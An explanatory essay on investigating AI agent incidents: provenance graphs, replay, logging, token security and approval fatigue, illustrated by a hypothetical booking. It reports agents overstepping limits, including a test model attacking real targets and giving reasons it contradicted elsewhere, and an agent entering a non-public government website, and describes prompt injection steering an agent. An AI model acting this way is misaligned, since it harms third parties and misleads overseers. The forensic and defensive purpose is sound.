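The time limits remove many false leads. If the agency's agent sent its order at 10:05, a page it opened at 10:07 can't have influenced the order, even though both appear in the log of the same booking.

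King and Chen tested BackTracker on three real attacks against a computer they had set up as bait, and on one simulated attack:

| Attack | Events in the log | Events in the graph | Events after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered login program | 1,204,166 | 9,825 | 28 |
| Second attack on the same day | Same log | 2,635 | 25 |
| Another attack through the web server | 382,955 | 2,414 | 41 |
| Simulated attack | 55,894,869 | 3,387 | 81 |

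The filters hid files that programs had read but not changed during the period. This is safe because the intruder can't have altered those files in that time. The filters also hid a few files that almost every login touches. Hiding these can remove a real link, so an administrator who finds no explanation should search again with fewer filters.

In the first attack, an intruder got in through the web server and left a file. One of the researchers noticed the file and ran it out of curiosity, and it replaced several system programs, including the login program. A log of who ran which command would have pointed to the researcher, but following the links further back led to the intruder.

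In *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality*, King, Mao and colleagues later extended such graphs across several computers. Someone investigating Ana's ticket would need to do the same, because the trail passes through three companies.

### Dependency explosion

Backward search works badly on long-running programs. If a browser has been open all day and then saves a harmful file, the log shows that the browser wrote the file and had contacted hundreds of websites, any of which could be the source. Researchers call this problem dependency explosion.

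*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) describes a 29-minute example in which a user visited 11 websites, viewed 14 emails and clicked a link in one of them, which led to a harmful download. An administrator who searched backward from the harmful program would reach the browser and find 225 network connections. The connection closest in time was to Google, so choosing it would have been a mistake. The browser had used 21 harmless connections between opening the malicious page and writing the file.

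The BEEP system divides a program's run into small units. Most long-running programs wait for something to happen, deal with it and then wait again, so BEEP treats each round as a separate unit. For example, each email a user opens is its own unit. BEEP also records when one unit passes work to another, as when the part of a browser that displays a page has another part save a file.

In the example, BEEP reduced the graph from 354 links to 23, and the reduced graph still led to the right email and website. An older method reduced it to 145 links but removed the path to the email, so a smaller graph isn't always better. Across three staged attacks, BEEP's graphs were on average about 41 times smaller than those from ordinary system logs. Three attacks is a small sample, but Lee and colleagues also found the same wait-and-respond structure in all 94 long-running programs they examined, which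 suggests the method would work widely. BEEP slowed programs by less than 1.4% and added about 12% to the size of the logs.

BEEP had to learn a program's structure from practice runs, which might not exercise every part of it. *MPI* (2017) avoided this problem by having developers mark the program's high-level tasks in its code. Its graphs were cleaner than BEEP's, and it took less time and storage. *Selective logging for accurate, space efficient forensic analysis and reducible execution replay* describes LogGC, which deletes log entries about things that can no longer affect anything else, such as a temporary file that no other program used. This cut logs to about a tenth of their size without making investigations less accurate.

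### Why language models bring the problem back

BEEP's method depends on programs handling one thing at a time. A language model doesn't work this way. Whenever it chooses an action, it can draw on everything in its context, meaning all the text the software has given it for that step. Suppose the agency's agent has 200 items in its context, including messages, web pages and search results, and then takes 50 actions. Any item may have influenced any action:

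```
200 items × 50 actions = 10,000 possible links
```

If the result of each action also goes into the context, each of the 50 actions may depend on every earlier one, which adds 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 possible dependencies.

Dividing the run into steps, as BEEP would, produces 50 units that each depend on the same 200 items. Dividing it by customer is more useful. If the agent starts every booking with an empty context, a promotional page it read for Ben can't affect Ana's ticket, so an investigator can ignore Ben's booking. This no longer holds if the agent's bookings share a memory. Dividing the run by customer also doesn't reduce the many possible links within Ana's own booking.

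King and Chen also kept their graphs small by ignoring weak influences, such as a change in the time a file was last opened. Such a change might affect a program, but an intruder could hardly use it to make the program do something specific. Investigators have no similar rule for text that a model reads, because one sentence near the end of a long page can determine the agent's next action.

When the context fills up during a long task, the software may replace older items with a summary that the model writes. Later actions then depend on the summary and, indirectly, on everything the model summarized. If the software deletes the originals, an investigator can't tell whether the summary was accurate.

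Asking the agent why it chose business class is quick and can suggest where to look first, but an investigator still has to test the answer. A model can give a reason that had little to do with its choice, as the UK incident described below illustrates. The same caution applies to the reasoning that many models write out before they act, which the log may contain.

### Recording, replaying and separating inputs

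Developers can have the software record dependencies as the agent works. Tallam describes PCAS, a system by Palumbo and colleagues that keeps a graph of how tool calls, results and messages depend on one another. A separate program checks each action against the graph before allowing it. These checks raised compliance with policy from 48% to 93% across several leading models. The test didn't measure how often an investigator could find the right cause afterwards. Like PROV's `used` relation, such a graph shows which items the model received but not which ones changed its decision.

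An investigator can directly test whether an input influenced an agent's action by replaying the run without that input. This is a practical version of the causal contribution that Hu and colleagues define, but it can take a lot of computing. A model may choose differently each time, so one rerun is weak evidence. Testing 200 inputs with 100 reruns each, plus 100 reruns with nothing removed for comparison, would take 20,100 reruns.

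Searching by halves takes far fewer reruns. The investigator removes half of the items and checks whether the agent still tends to choose business class. If it doesn't, the cause is probably in the removed half; otherwise, it is probably in the remaining half. Repeating this narrows 200 items to one in at most eight rounds, or about 800 reruns. The early rounds are the least reliable, because an agent missing half of its information may fail for unrelated reasons.

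Replay can also miss causes that duplicate each other. Suppose two promotional pages both told the agent to choose business class, and either would have been enough. Removing one leaves the result unchanged, so each page appears to have contributed nothing:

```
contribution of page A = 0.70 − 0.70 = 0
contribution of page B = 0.70 − 0.70 = 0
```

Removing both would reveal their effect, but 200 items form 19,900 pairs, so the investigator needs some reason to suspect these two.

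The agent must also not buy another ticket each time investigators rerun it, so the software has to answer its requests with the airline's stored replies. If the agent asks for something new, the software has no stored reply to give. Replay was easier for King and Chen because they ran their honeypot, a computer set up as bait for attackers, inside software that could repeat everything it did, instruction by instruction.

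The third method prevents some of the links from forming. If the software keeps untrusted text away from the part of the system that makes decisions, an investigator can rule out that text as a cause. Tallam cites a formal version by Garby and colleagues, who prove that, under their rules, information from untrusted sources can't influence protected actions.

This is hard to apply strictly to shopping, because Ana's assistant has to read prices on websites it doesn't control. One compromise is to have a separate model read the page and return only fixed fields, in this case a price, a time and a flight number. A hidden instruction to choose business class wouldn't fit into any of these fields. The page could still give a false price, but the investigator would know which three values to check.

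Separation reduces the number of possible causes, recording lists the ones that remain, and replay tests the few that look likely. Replay is worth the effort mainly for serious incidents. Developers have to set up separation and recording before an incident happens.

### Finding the agent and the step that failed

Several teams have tested whether a language model can read the log of a failed task and identify where it went wrong. The best-known test is Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each run, human experts marked the agent responsible for the failure and the step at which it made the decisive mistake, defined as the earliest step where a correct action would have turned the failure into a success.

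The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step was right 14.2%. Models were better at finding the agent when shown the whole log at once, and better at finding the step when they went through the log one step at a time. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

Later work improved on this. In *Abduct, Act, Predict*, West, Weng and colleagues (2025) had a model infer why an agent acted as it did, propose a correction and predict what would have happened next. This method found the step that caused the failure in 47% of runs from automatically designed systems, compared with 17% for the method they started from. On runs from a hand-designed system, which were harder, the figures were 29% and 12%. In *AgenTracer* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a small model on runs with planted faults and on failed runs replayed with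 corrections. It outperformed much larger models by up to 18% on Who&When.

These results date from 2025, and today's models are much stronger, so the exact scores are a poor guide to what a current model could do. The gap between finding the agent and finding the step is more likely to last, because a log usually has a few agents and many more steps. The readers in *Hearsay* could usually name what had gone wrong, so models may also be better at describing a failure than at locating it.

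Even a method with a perfect score could give a disputed answer, because the answer depends on the rule for choosing the decisive step. When Ana's request for a refundable ticket turned into "a flexible ticket", any of three agents could have saved the booking. The assistant could have written "refundable", the agency's agent could have asked what "flexible" meant, or the airline's agent could have checked before selling. The Who&When rule picks the assistant because it acted first, but that is a convention, and a court might prefer another. Hu and colleagues, for example, would count a party's contribution toward its responsibility only if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

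### The UK AI Security Institute's test

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. Agents in a cybersecurity test had acted against real people and organizations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute contained the incident within about an hour. It had run the test 122 times with several models, and agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. In the most serious one, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project but did no real-world harm.

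The records showed fairly clearly what happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the cases to Mythos 5, across 43 runs. If both organizations counted the same way, the other 79 runs produced only one case. The runs shared the same task, so the task's design alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

It is less clear what the agents had permission to do. AISI had asked them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic calls the actions unsanctioned because they went beyond the test's intended scope, but AISI hadn't written all of that scope down. Cyber Daily reports that the instructions didn't forbid social engineering (manipulating people) because it wasn't clear to AISI that models with alignment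 training needed to be told not to do it. AISI had also set up the task incorrectly, so it had no apparent solution, and AISI thought this had pushed the models toward more extreme methods.

An investigator who compared the actions only with the written instructions might therefore find no rule against some of them. Those actions were still unauthorized, because no reasonable reader would take a test on a simulated network as permission to attack strangers. But the investigator would have to rely on that judgment, as Ana's bank would when interpreting "cheap".

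The hardest part was explaining why the model attacked, which AISI (2026) examined in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, which, if true, would make the attack part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by recreating the situation in a simulation. It found that the model's arguments for the belief were invalid, and that the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

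These findings are good evidence against taking the model's stated reason at face value. An investigator with only the original log couldn't have compared the model's actions with its answers to direct questions. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies.

Investigators also need to know which logs exist. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models gained access to other organizations' systems during tests. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth case, from January.

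Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. It found the same four cases and no others as serious. This second search is much stronger evidence that nothing similar remains in the transcripts it covered, but it depends on how well Claude could recognize an incident.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case began with an ordinary request. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it gained unauthorized access to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages that the government presented to parliament:

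| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI documents the breach after reviewing billions of test and training runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the website | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its system | 88 |

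Here too, the company's records could connect the breach to an agent and a task. The agency learned of the breach from OpenAI nearly three months later. Until then, the agency had no reason to look for an AI company's agent in the website's logs.

The records were less conclusive about what the agent had seen. In an email quoted by Information Age, OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company said the agent had accessed aggregate statistics and file names. In late September, investigators were still establishing the full extent of the agent's activity.

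How much weight to give a review that found no evidence depends on the records it examined. If OpenAI's log contains every request the agent sent and every reply it received, and none of the replies contain patient records, that is close to proof that the agent obtained none. Gaps in the log would make the evidence much weaker. The website's own logs could resolve the question because they come from the agency, which has no reason to protect OpenAI, although it has some reason to play down a weakness in its own system.

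The public can't make this comparison. On 10 November, the Australian government released 18 recommendations from a review of the incident but not the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). One recommendation is to consider requiring companies to report AI safety incidents within a set time. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a dedicated regulator with significant penalties.

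A request to research medical spending doesn't authorize an agent to enter non-public parts of a government website, but it may authorize a lot of browsing. The same questions arise as in the UK case: who set the task, what limits they gave the agent, and whether anything enforced those limits. Knowing that the agent belonged to OpenAI doesn't answer them.

### The minimum record

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents into system factors (such as training data), contextual factors (such as a prompt injection) and cognitive errors (such as misunderstanding a request). The UK case may have involved all three: a model with its safeguards off, a task with no apparent solution, and bad reasoning about whether the targets were real.

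Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools so that they can tell these causes apart. They distinguish between what a company should put in an incident report and what it should keep and provide on request. This distinction matters because the most useful material, such as a model's written reasoning or its browsing history, is often too sensitive to publish.

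An investigator who wants to trace an action to a person also needs the authorization and every hand-off. Combined with the lessons of the two incidents, this gives a short list:

| What to keep | What it would show about Ana's ticket |
|---|---|
| Her words, the limits she approved, and any later changes, with times | Whether the ticket was within her permission when the airline sold it |
| Each agent's identity and operator, and the limits at each hand-off | Where a limit disappeared or grew |
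| The model's exact version, settings and standing instructions | Whether a rerun tests the same system |
| Everything in the context at each action, including the originals behind any summary | Which texts could have led to business class |
| Every tool call and its full reply | What the agent saw, and how to rerun it without buying another ticket |
| The service's own record of each request | Whether the agency's account is true |
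| A shared trace identifier and a list of all the logs that exist | Which records belong together, and which are missing |

The software can keep the whole context in less space by storing each item once and saving, for each action, a list of the items' digital fingerprints. In the earlier example, this means 10,000 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 320 kilobytes, plus the 200 items themselves. The old model may be harder to keep than the text. Once its developer withdraws it, nobody outside the company can rerun the booking, and a rerun on a newer model shows only what the newer model would do.

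Companies also have to keep these records for longer than an incident can go unnoticed. If Services Australia had deleted its website's logs after 60 days, the entries for 19 June would have been gone more than three weeks before OpenAI's email arrived.

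## False links and missing links in the chain

Keeping records for a long time helps only if they identify the right people and cover every step. An investigator who follows a false link can end up at someone who had nothing to do with the action, and a missing link can end the search at a company that has no record of Ana.

### Valid signatures, wrong conclusion

Suppose the airline checked every signature it received with the order for the €1,140 ticket, and all were valid. Its record could still be misleading in four ways:

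| What happened | What the airline's record suggests | Defence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief used a stolen token | Ana's assistant made the request | Bind the token to a key | The thief may have the key too |
| A thief forged a token with the issuer's stolen key | Ana gave permission | Have the issuer record every token it issues | Other companies may be unable to check that record |
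| Someone attached a real token to another purchase | Ana approved this purchase | Bind the token to one task | The agent can still misunderstand the task |
| A stranger's text steered an honest agent | Ana's request led to this purchase | Track untrusted inputs | A shopping agent has to read untrusted pages |

Many tokens work for anyone who holds them. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, describes how hackers captured a Microsoft engineer's token in 2021 and replayed it to enter the company's network as that engineer. A login record would have wrongly identified the hackers as the engineer.

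Binding a token to a key, as AP2 does with open mandates, makes a stolen token much less useful, because a thief who copied only the token couldn't sign with the assistant's secret key. Binding doesn't help if the thief controls the assistant's computer and can make it sign, or if several agents share one key.

Shared accounts are common, according to an industry survey reported by Help Net Security, but independent figures are scarce. The AI Agent Index counts the systems that sign their requests, but that count doesn't measure how organizations set them up.

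The same hackers, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, went further in 2023 and forged tokens for other people's mailboxes, using a secret signing key they had obtained, which Microsoft created in 2016. Binding alone wouldn't have stopped them, because a forger can bind a forged token to their own key. The Board recommends that cloud companies record every token they issue and reject any that isn't in the record. But it notes that this isn't possible for outside services that rely on the cloud company's logins, so an airline in that position would have little more than the signature to check.

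A token can also be genuine but belong to a different task. Suppose Ana had also approved a €1,200 business-class flight to Madrid for work. If someone attached that approval to the Lisbon order, the combination would be false even though both parts were authentic. A signature that covers the destination, date and price prevents this. Amazon's cloud service similarly requires each signature to authorize one specific action. Amazon's customers can safely repeat a signed request, but repeating a purchase could buy a second ticket, so the airline would also need to keep a list of approvals it has already used.

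HDP's session check blocks a stolen token in any other session, but one session might cover both of Ana's trips. Where security matters more, Dalugoda advises token lifetimes of minutes instead of the default 24 hours. Investigators could also find misused tokens faster if logs connected each token to the login it came from. According to the Board, the logs available to Microsoft's customers in 2023 didn't show this connection.

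### The confused deputy

In prompt injection, the agent uses its real authority to follow a stranger's instructions, and nobody steals or forges anything. Programmers knew about this kind of failure long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Tymshare's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

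A log would have shown an authorized program writing to a file it was allowed to change. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and had no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for choosing between them, but some programs soon needed authority from more than two sources.

Hardy preferred capabilities, which both identify a file and grant permission to use it. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler one for the output file, and would have had none for the billing file.

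Surapani and colleagues see prompt injection as a variant of the same problem, in which untrusted text causes an agent to misuse the user's authority. The author of the promotional page can't spend Ana's money directly, but can use the page's text to make the agency's agent spend it. Capabilities would limit the damage. If the agent held only Ana's permission while working on her booking, the page couldn't make it charge Ben's card. The page could still make it choose business class for Ana if her permission allowed that.

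In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that a complete fix for prompt injection is unlikely. Older software can separate instructions from data, but a language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore calls these models "inherently confusable" and recommends using ordinary code to limit what they can do. David C also recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output. Failed tool calls deserve particular attention because attackers probably need several attempts.

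David C also passes on a simple rule that when a model reads someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, the agency's agent could no longer order anything for Ana after reading the promotional page. To apply it, software has to track which texts the model has read. Rajani, Garg and Rezk give this approach some theoretical support in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They define mathematically when a program is free of confused deputy attacks, and relate the definition to information-flow integrity, which concerns what untrusted inputs may influence.

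Applied strictly, the rule would prevent agents from shopping, because shopping requires reading sellers' pages. A practical compromise is to let the agent prepare an order after reading outside text, but require Ana's approval before it buys anything. The approval step protects her only if she notices that the order is for business class.

### Can delegation records reveal an injected instruction?

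Dalugoda argues that agents currently have no signal to tell a delegated instruction from an injected one, and that HDP's records can provide it. The paper reports no experiment on this, but it describes the protocol in enough detail to work through the likely cases.

Suppose a stranger's program contacts the airline's agent and claims to act for Ana. The program has no valid token, so the airline's agent can refuse the request. HDP helps here if the airline requires a token.

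Suppose the promotional page contains an instruction for the agency's agent to order business class. The agency's agent already has Ana's token, so it adds a genuine hop and the chain stays valid, as in the earlier example of the overnight layover. The record may even do harm, because the airline's agent might have treated an unsigned request more cautiously.

Dalugoda expects some injected actions to leave a gap in the chain because the agent acts without adding a hop. Such a gap is worth investigating, but a badly written agent would leave one too, and a tricked agent would have no particular reason to skip adding the hop.

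The agency's agent could instead treat text as an instruction only if it came with a token, so it would treat the page, which has none, as information. The rule is sensible, but a language model can't be relied on to follow it, for the reason David C gives. If ordinary code enforced the rule, the protection would come mainly from tracking untrusted inputs. HDP's records can therefore help an agent reject unauthorized senders, but they help little when an authorized agent has read a stranger's text.

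### How records go missing

Some services never receive the record. Sweeney (2026), an engineer building a tool for delegating credentials, describes consumer agents that shop across many retail sites. Some of these sites have no OAuth server and recognize customers only by a browser cookie. In a message to an IETF mailing list, Sweeney asks for receipts tied to the details of an action even when the site doesn't use OAuth. Such a receipt would give Ana evidence from her assistant's side, but the shop's log would still show only a login in her name.

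If Ana runs an agent on her own laptop, the only log of what it read may be on that laptop. She could delete the log, or might never have turned logging on. The airline would have reason to doubt any log she produced later.

Companies that trace requests to find slow software often keep only a sample. If each request passed through five companies and each independently kept a random 10%, only one request in 100,000 would have a complete trace. If the first company chose the sample and the others kept the same requests, one in ten would. That is still too few for purchases, so a company could keep the records of every purchase and sample only the searches.

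Records also expire at different times. If the assistant's provider keeps its logs for a year, the airline for two years and the agency for 30 days, the complete chain lasts 30 days.

### The odds of a complete chain

Small gaps add up quickly. If each of five hops keeps a usable record with the same probability, and the hops are independent, the chance of a complete chain is:

```
0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59
0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03
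```

If each of five hops independently succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain is complete in 59% of cases. At 50% per hop, that falls to 3%. Each hop would have to succeed about 98% of the time for the chain to be complete in 90% of cases.

Real failures may not be independent. If every fault affected all five hops together, 90% per hop would give complete chains in 90% of cases. If no two hops failed on the same request, only 50% of chains would be complete. The worst hop also limits the result. Even with independent failures, four hops at 99% and one at 50% give complete chains in only 48% of cases. Improving the worst record-keeper therefore helps most, but that may be a small travel agency with little to gain from better records.

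US government agencies have found good logging coverage hard to achieve. In 2021, after the SolarWinds intrusion, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued logging rules in memorandum M-21-31, which gave agencies until August 2023 to reach the top tier. *Cybersecurity* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that three of 23 agencies had done so. Another three were at the basic tier, and 17 were at tier zero, labelled "not effective". Agencies blamed technical difficulties and a lack of staff, among other things. In May 2026, GAO still listed its logging recommendations to 19 agencies as open.

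That month, Vought (2026) replaced the rules with a new memorandum, M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*. He wrote that keeping vast amounts of data with no clear use had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) adds that agencies needed new tools to make sense of the data. An analyst quoted by CyberScoop asked whether cancelling the old rules before the new ones were fully in place might do harm.

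The new memorandum sets minimum percentages for four levels of logging. Each system needs an inventory that lists a certain share of its equipment, and usable logs for a certain share of the equipment on that list. The last two columns of this table multiply those minimums:

| Level | Equipment in the inventory | Listed equipment with usable logs | All equipment with usable logs | Five such hops in a row |
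|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 50% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 64% | 11% |
| 3 | 90% | 90% | 81% | 35% |
| 4 | 95% | 95% | 90% | 60% |

The calculation assumes that unlisted equipment has no usable logs and that each hop is equally likely to run on any piece of equipment. It gives a rough lower limit, not a forecast. But a system could reach the highest level and still leave two out of five such chains incomplete.

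Vought also requires agencies to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. The logs must be able to show which identity performed an operation. For an agent, that identity could be a shared account, so an agency could meet the requirement without knowing who authorized the action.

### The log that State had paid for

In 2023, intruders used forged tokens to open the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary. The mail system treated the intruders as valid users. The best evidence was in a log called MailItemsAccessed, which tracked access to each mailbox, but Microsoft provided it only to customers with a premium licence.

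The State Department had bought that licence. Its security staff had also written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert went off on 16 June, and State told Microsoft, which hadn't detected the intrusion itself.

The Commerce Department didn't have the licence. Microsoft notified it on 23 June and turned on the enhanced logging, but the new logs couldn't show anything earlier. Microsoft first gave 21 June as the date the intruders accessed Commerce's data, but audit logs it provided later showed access as early as 6 June. British investigators had trouble checking Microsoft's claims of earlier activity because the UK victims didn't have the enhanced logs either.

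Paying for the log wasn't enough. The Board heard that few organizations analysed it in detail because it contained so much data. State's logging was also incomplete, as it was one of the agencies that GAO told to finish implementing M-21-31. State caught the intrusion with one relevant log because its staff had decided in advance what to look for.

Microsoft's own records had gaps too. The company dated the start of the intrusion to 15 May, but it normally kept logs for only 30 days, so the intrusion may have started earlier. It investigated 46 hypotheses about how the hackers obtained the key, but still hadn't found the answer when the Board finished its review. Cancelling the key did help investigators, because any later attempt to use it had to come from the intruders.

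The Board recommended that cloud companies include security logs in their basic service at no extra charge, and that they keep logs of access to signing keys for as long as a key is in use and at least two years afterwards. In 2024 Microsoft and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, tested free expanded logging with a few agencies and later extended it to all agencies, according to Federal News Network. An agent provider that charged extra for delegation records would create the same problem for Ana, who would not learn that she needed them until the ticket arrived.

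### Do platforms keep content credentials?

A company may also receive a good record and discard it. The best evidence of this comes from Content Credentials, an open standard from an industry coalition called C2PA. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a credential is a set of signed statements about a media file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. Screenshots and most uploads remove the credential.

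The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025) tested whether platforms keep a video's credentials, using one AI-generated video. None of the eight platforms kept them. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was altered or synthetic, in a description they had to click to see. Several of the platforms or their owners belonged to the coalition behind the credentials standard.

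Platforms have become better at labelling AI-generated content. Indicator, an online publication, found correct labels on 169 of 516 AI-generated posts in its first audit. In its second, reported in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of such content, but Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded files from ten AI tools to four platforms in September 2026. The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61%), including 14 of 17 on Instagram. The tests used different files and tools, so they don't measure the improvement precisely.

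A label is less useful than the record behind it. A platform can read a credential, show a label and then delete the credential, which leaves the next company nothing to check. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their files again, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own tools could still detect. TikTok had added new signals based on its own labels.

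Someone who removes a credential can also replace it with a false one. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that someone can strip the original credential, alter the content and sign it again. The travel agency could similarly discard Ana's chain and start a new one under its own name.

Watermarks, which are hidden in the content itself, suggest a partial remedy. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that a watermark carries less information than a credential but can survive long enough to reconnect a file to a fuller record elsewhere. Agents could similarly put a short trace identifier in a field that airlines already store, such as the customer's reference, while the assistant's provider keeps the full chain. An airline that discarded every unfamiliar field would still have the identifier.

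### Refuse, limit, or accept and mark

An incomplete chain can be weak evidence of fraud. Suppose agents make 1,000 airline bookings, of which ten are fraudulent and have incomplete chains. If 59% of honest chains stay complete, about 406 of the 990 honest bookings will also have incomplete chains. Only 2.4% of the bookings with incomplete chains would then be fraudulent, so an airline that refused them all would mostly turn away honest customers.

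If each hop kept its record 99% of the time, only about 49 honest bookings would be incomplete, and 17% of the incomplete bookings would be fraudulent. A missing record becomes better evidence of fraud as record-keeping improves. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) makes the related point that to deter people from removing credentials from media, a platform would have to treat missing credentials as suspicious, so genuine content would need them too.

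For now, the airline should decide mainly by which link is missing and whether it can undo the sale:

| State of the chain | Refundable or cheap ticket | Expensive, non-refundable ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's signed limits arrived, but one agent is unidentified | Accept within the limits and mark the gap | Accept within the limits and mark the gap |
| Ana's limits are missing | Hold the seat, or sell a refundable fare and mark the gap | Refuse until Ana confirms directly |
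| Two records contradict each other | Hold the seat and investigate | Refuse and investigate |

Contradictory records call for more caution than missing ones. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* observes that missing credentials leave a media file's origin unresolved, while conflicting records give a reviewer a specific discrepancy to investigate.

An agent should never gain anything by leaving out a record. If the airline refuses to sell a €1,140 ticket because Ana's limit is €300, but sells the same ticket to an agent that presents no limit, a dishonest agent can get the ticket by withholding the record of the limit. The airline can't fully prevent this while agents can log in as Ana through an ordinary browser. It could reduce the risk by asking Ana directly to confirm every expensive, non-refundable purchase, whoever appears to be making it, though applying this rule to all customers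 would inconvenience people who book for themselves.

When the airline accepts a booking with a gap in the chain, it should record exactly what it couldn't verify. An investigator who reads "Order from Lisbon Travel Ltd, signature valid; customer name supplied by the agency; permission not checked" will know where to look next.

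## Whether people can read and use the record

A note about what the airline couldn't verify is useful only if the reader understands it. At least three people may have to read parts of the record that Ana's agent leaves. Ana sees requests for approval, her landlord receives emails that her assistant wrote for her, and an investigator reads the trace after something goes wrong.

### Ana approves an action

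Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, used to ask the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic therefore gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and included one request with a clearly dangerous command in each session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

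The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, and Anthropic was arguing for a change to its product. Even so, real users could do several times better than 13.6% and still miss many dangerous commands.

Users can't judge some requests, however carefully they read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't include enough information for the user to judge it. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. Ana would have the same problem with a request to "confirm booking LX-4471".

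### What a habitual approval proves

An approval is evidence of what Ana wanted only if she would probably have refused something she didn't want. The strength of that evidence is a ratio:

```
strength = P(she approves, if she wants it)
         ÷ P(she approves, if she doesn't)
```

Suppose Ana approves 99% of the actions she wants, and misses unwanted ones as often as Anthropic's testers missed dangerous commands. Suppose also that before seeing her approval, an investigator thinks it equally likely that she did or didn't want the ticket:

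| How Ana reads requests | Strength of her approval | Chance that she wanted the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Like a tester early in a session | 0.99 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 1.2 | 54% |
| Like a tester after 50 requests | 0.99 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.04 | 51% |
| Carefully, refusing 90% of unwanted actions | 0.99 ÷ 0.10 ≈ 10 | 91% |

A digital signature doesn't change these figures, because it shows only that the approval came from Ana's key. (The approval's legal effect is a separate question.) To judge how much an approval means, an investigator needs to know exactly what the screen displayed, how many requests Ana had already answered that day, and how long she looked at this one.

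### Fewer requests, risk-based requests and preset limits

Asking people to approve a whole plan instead of each step can reduce fatigue. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, but 3% of individual requests. They may have read the plans more closely, although a plan also contains more to disagree with. Ana would get one request showing the finished order, with its price, cabin and refund terms.

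Another way is to let a model judge the risk, as in Claude Code's "auto mode", which lets safe commands through and blocks dangerous ones. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the tester study. After a block, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that this can feel like overreach when the user objects to the aim and not just the method. For example, if Ana's wallet blocks payment for a business-class seat, she doesn't want her assistant to try for one on another airline.

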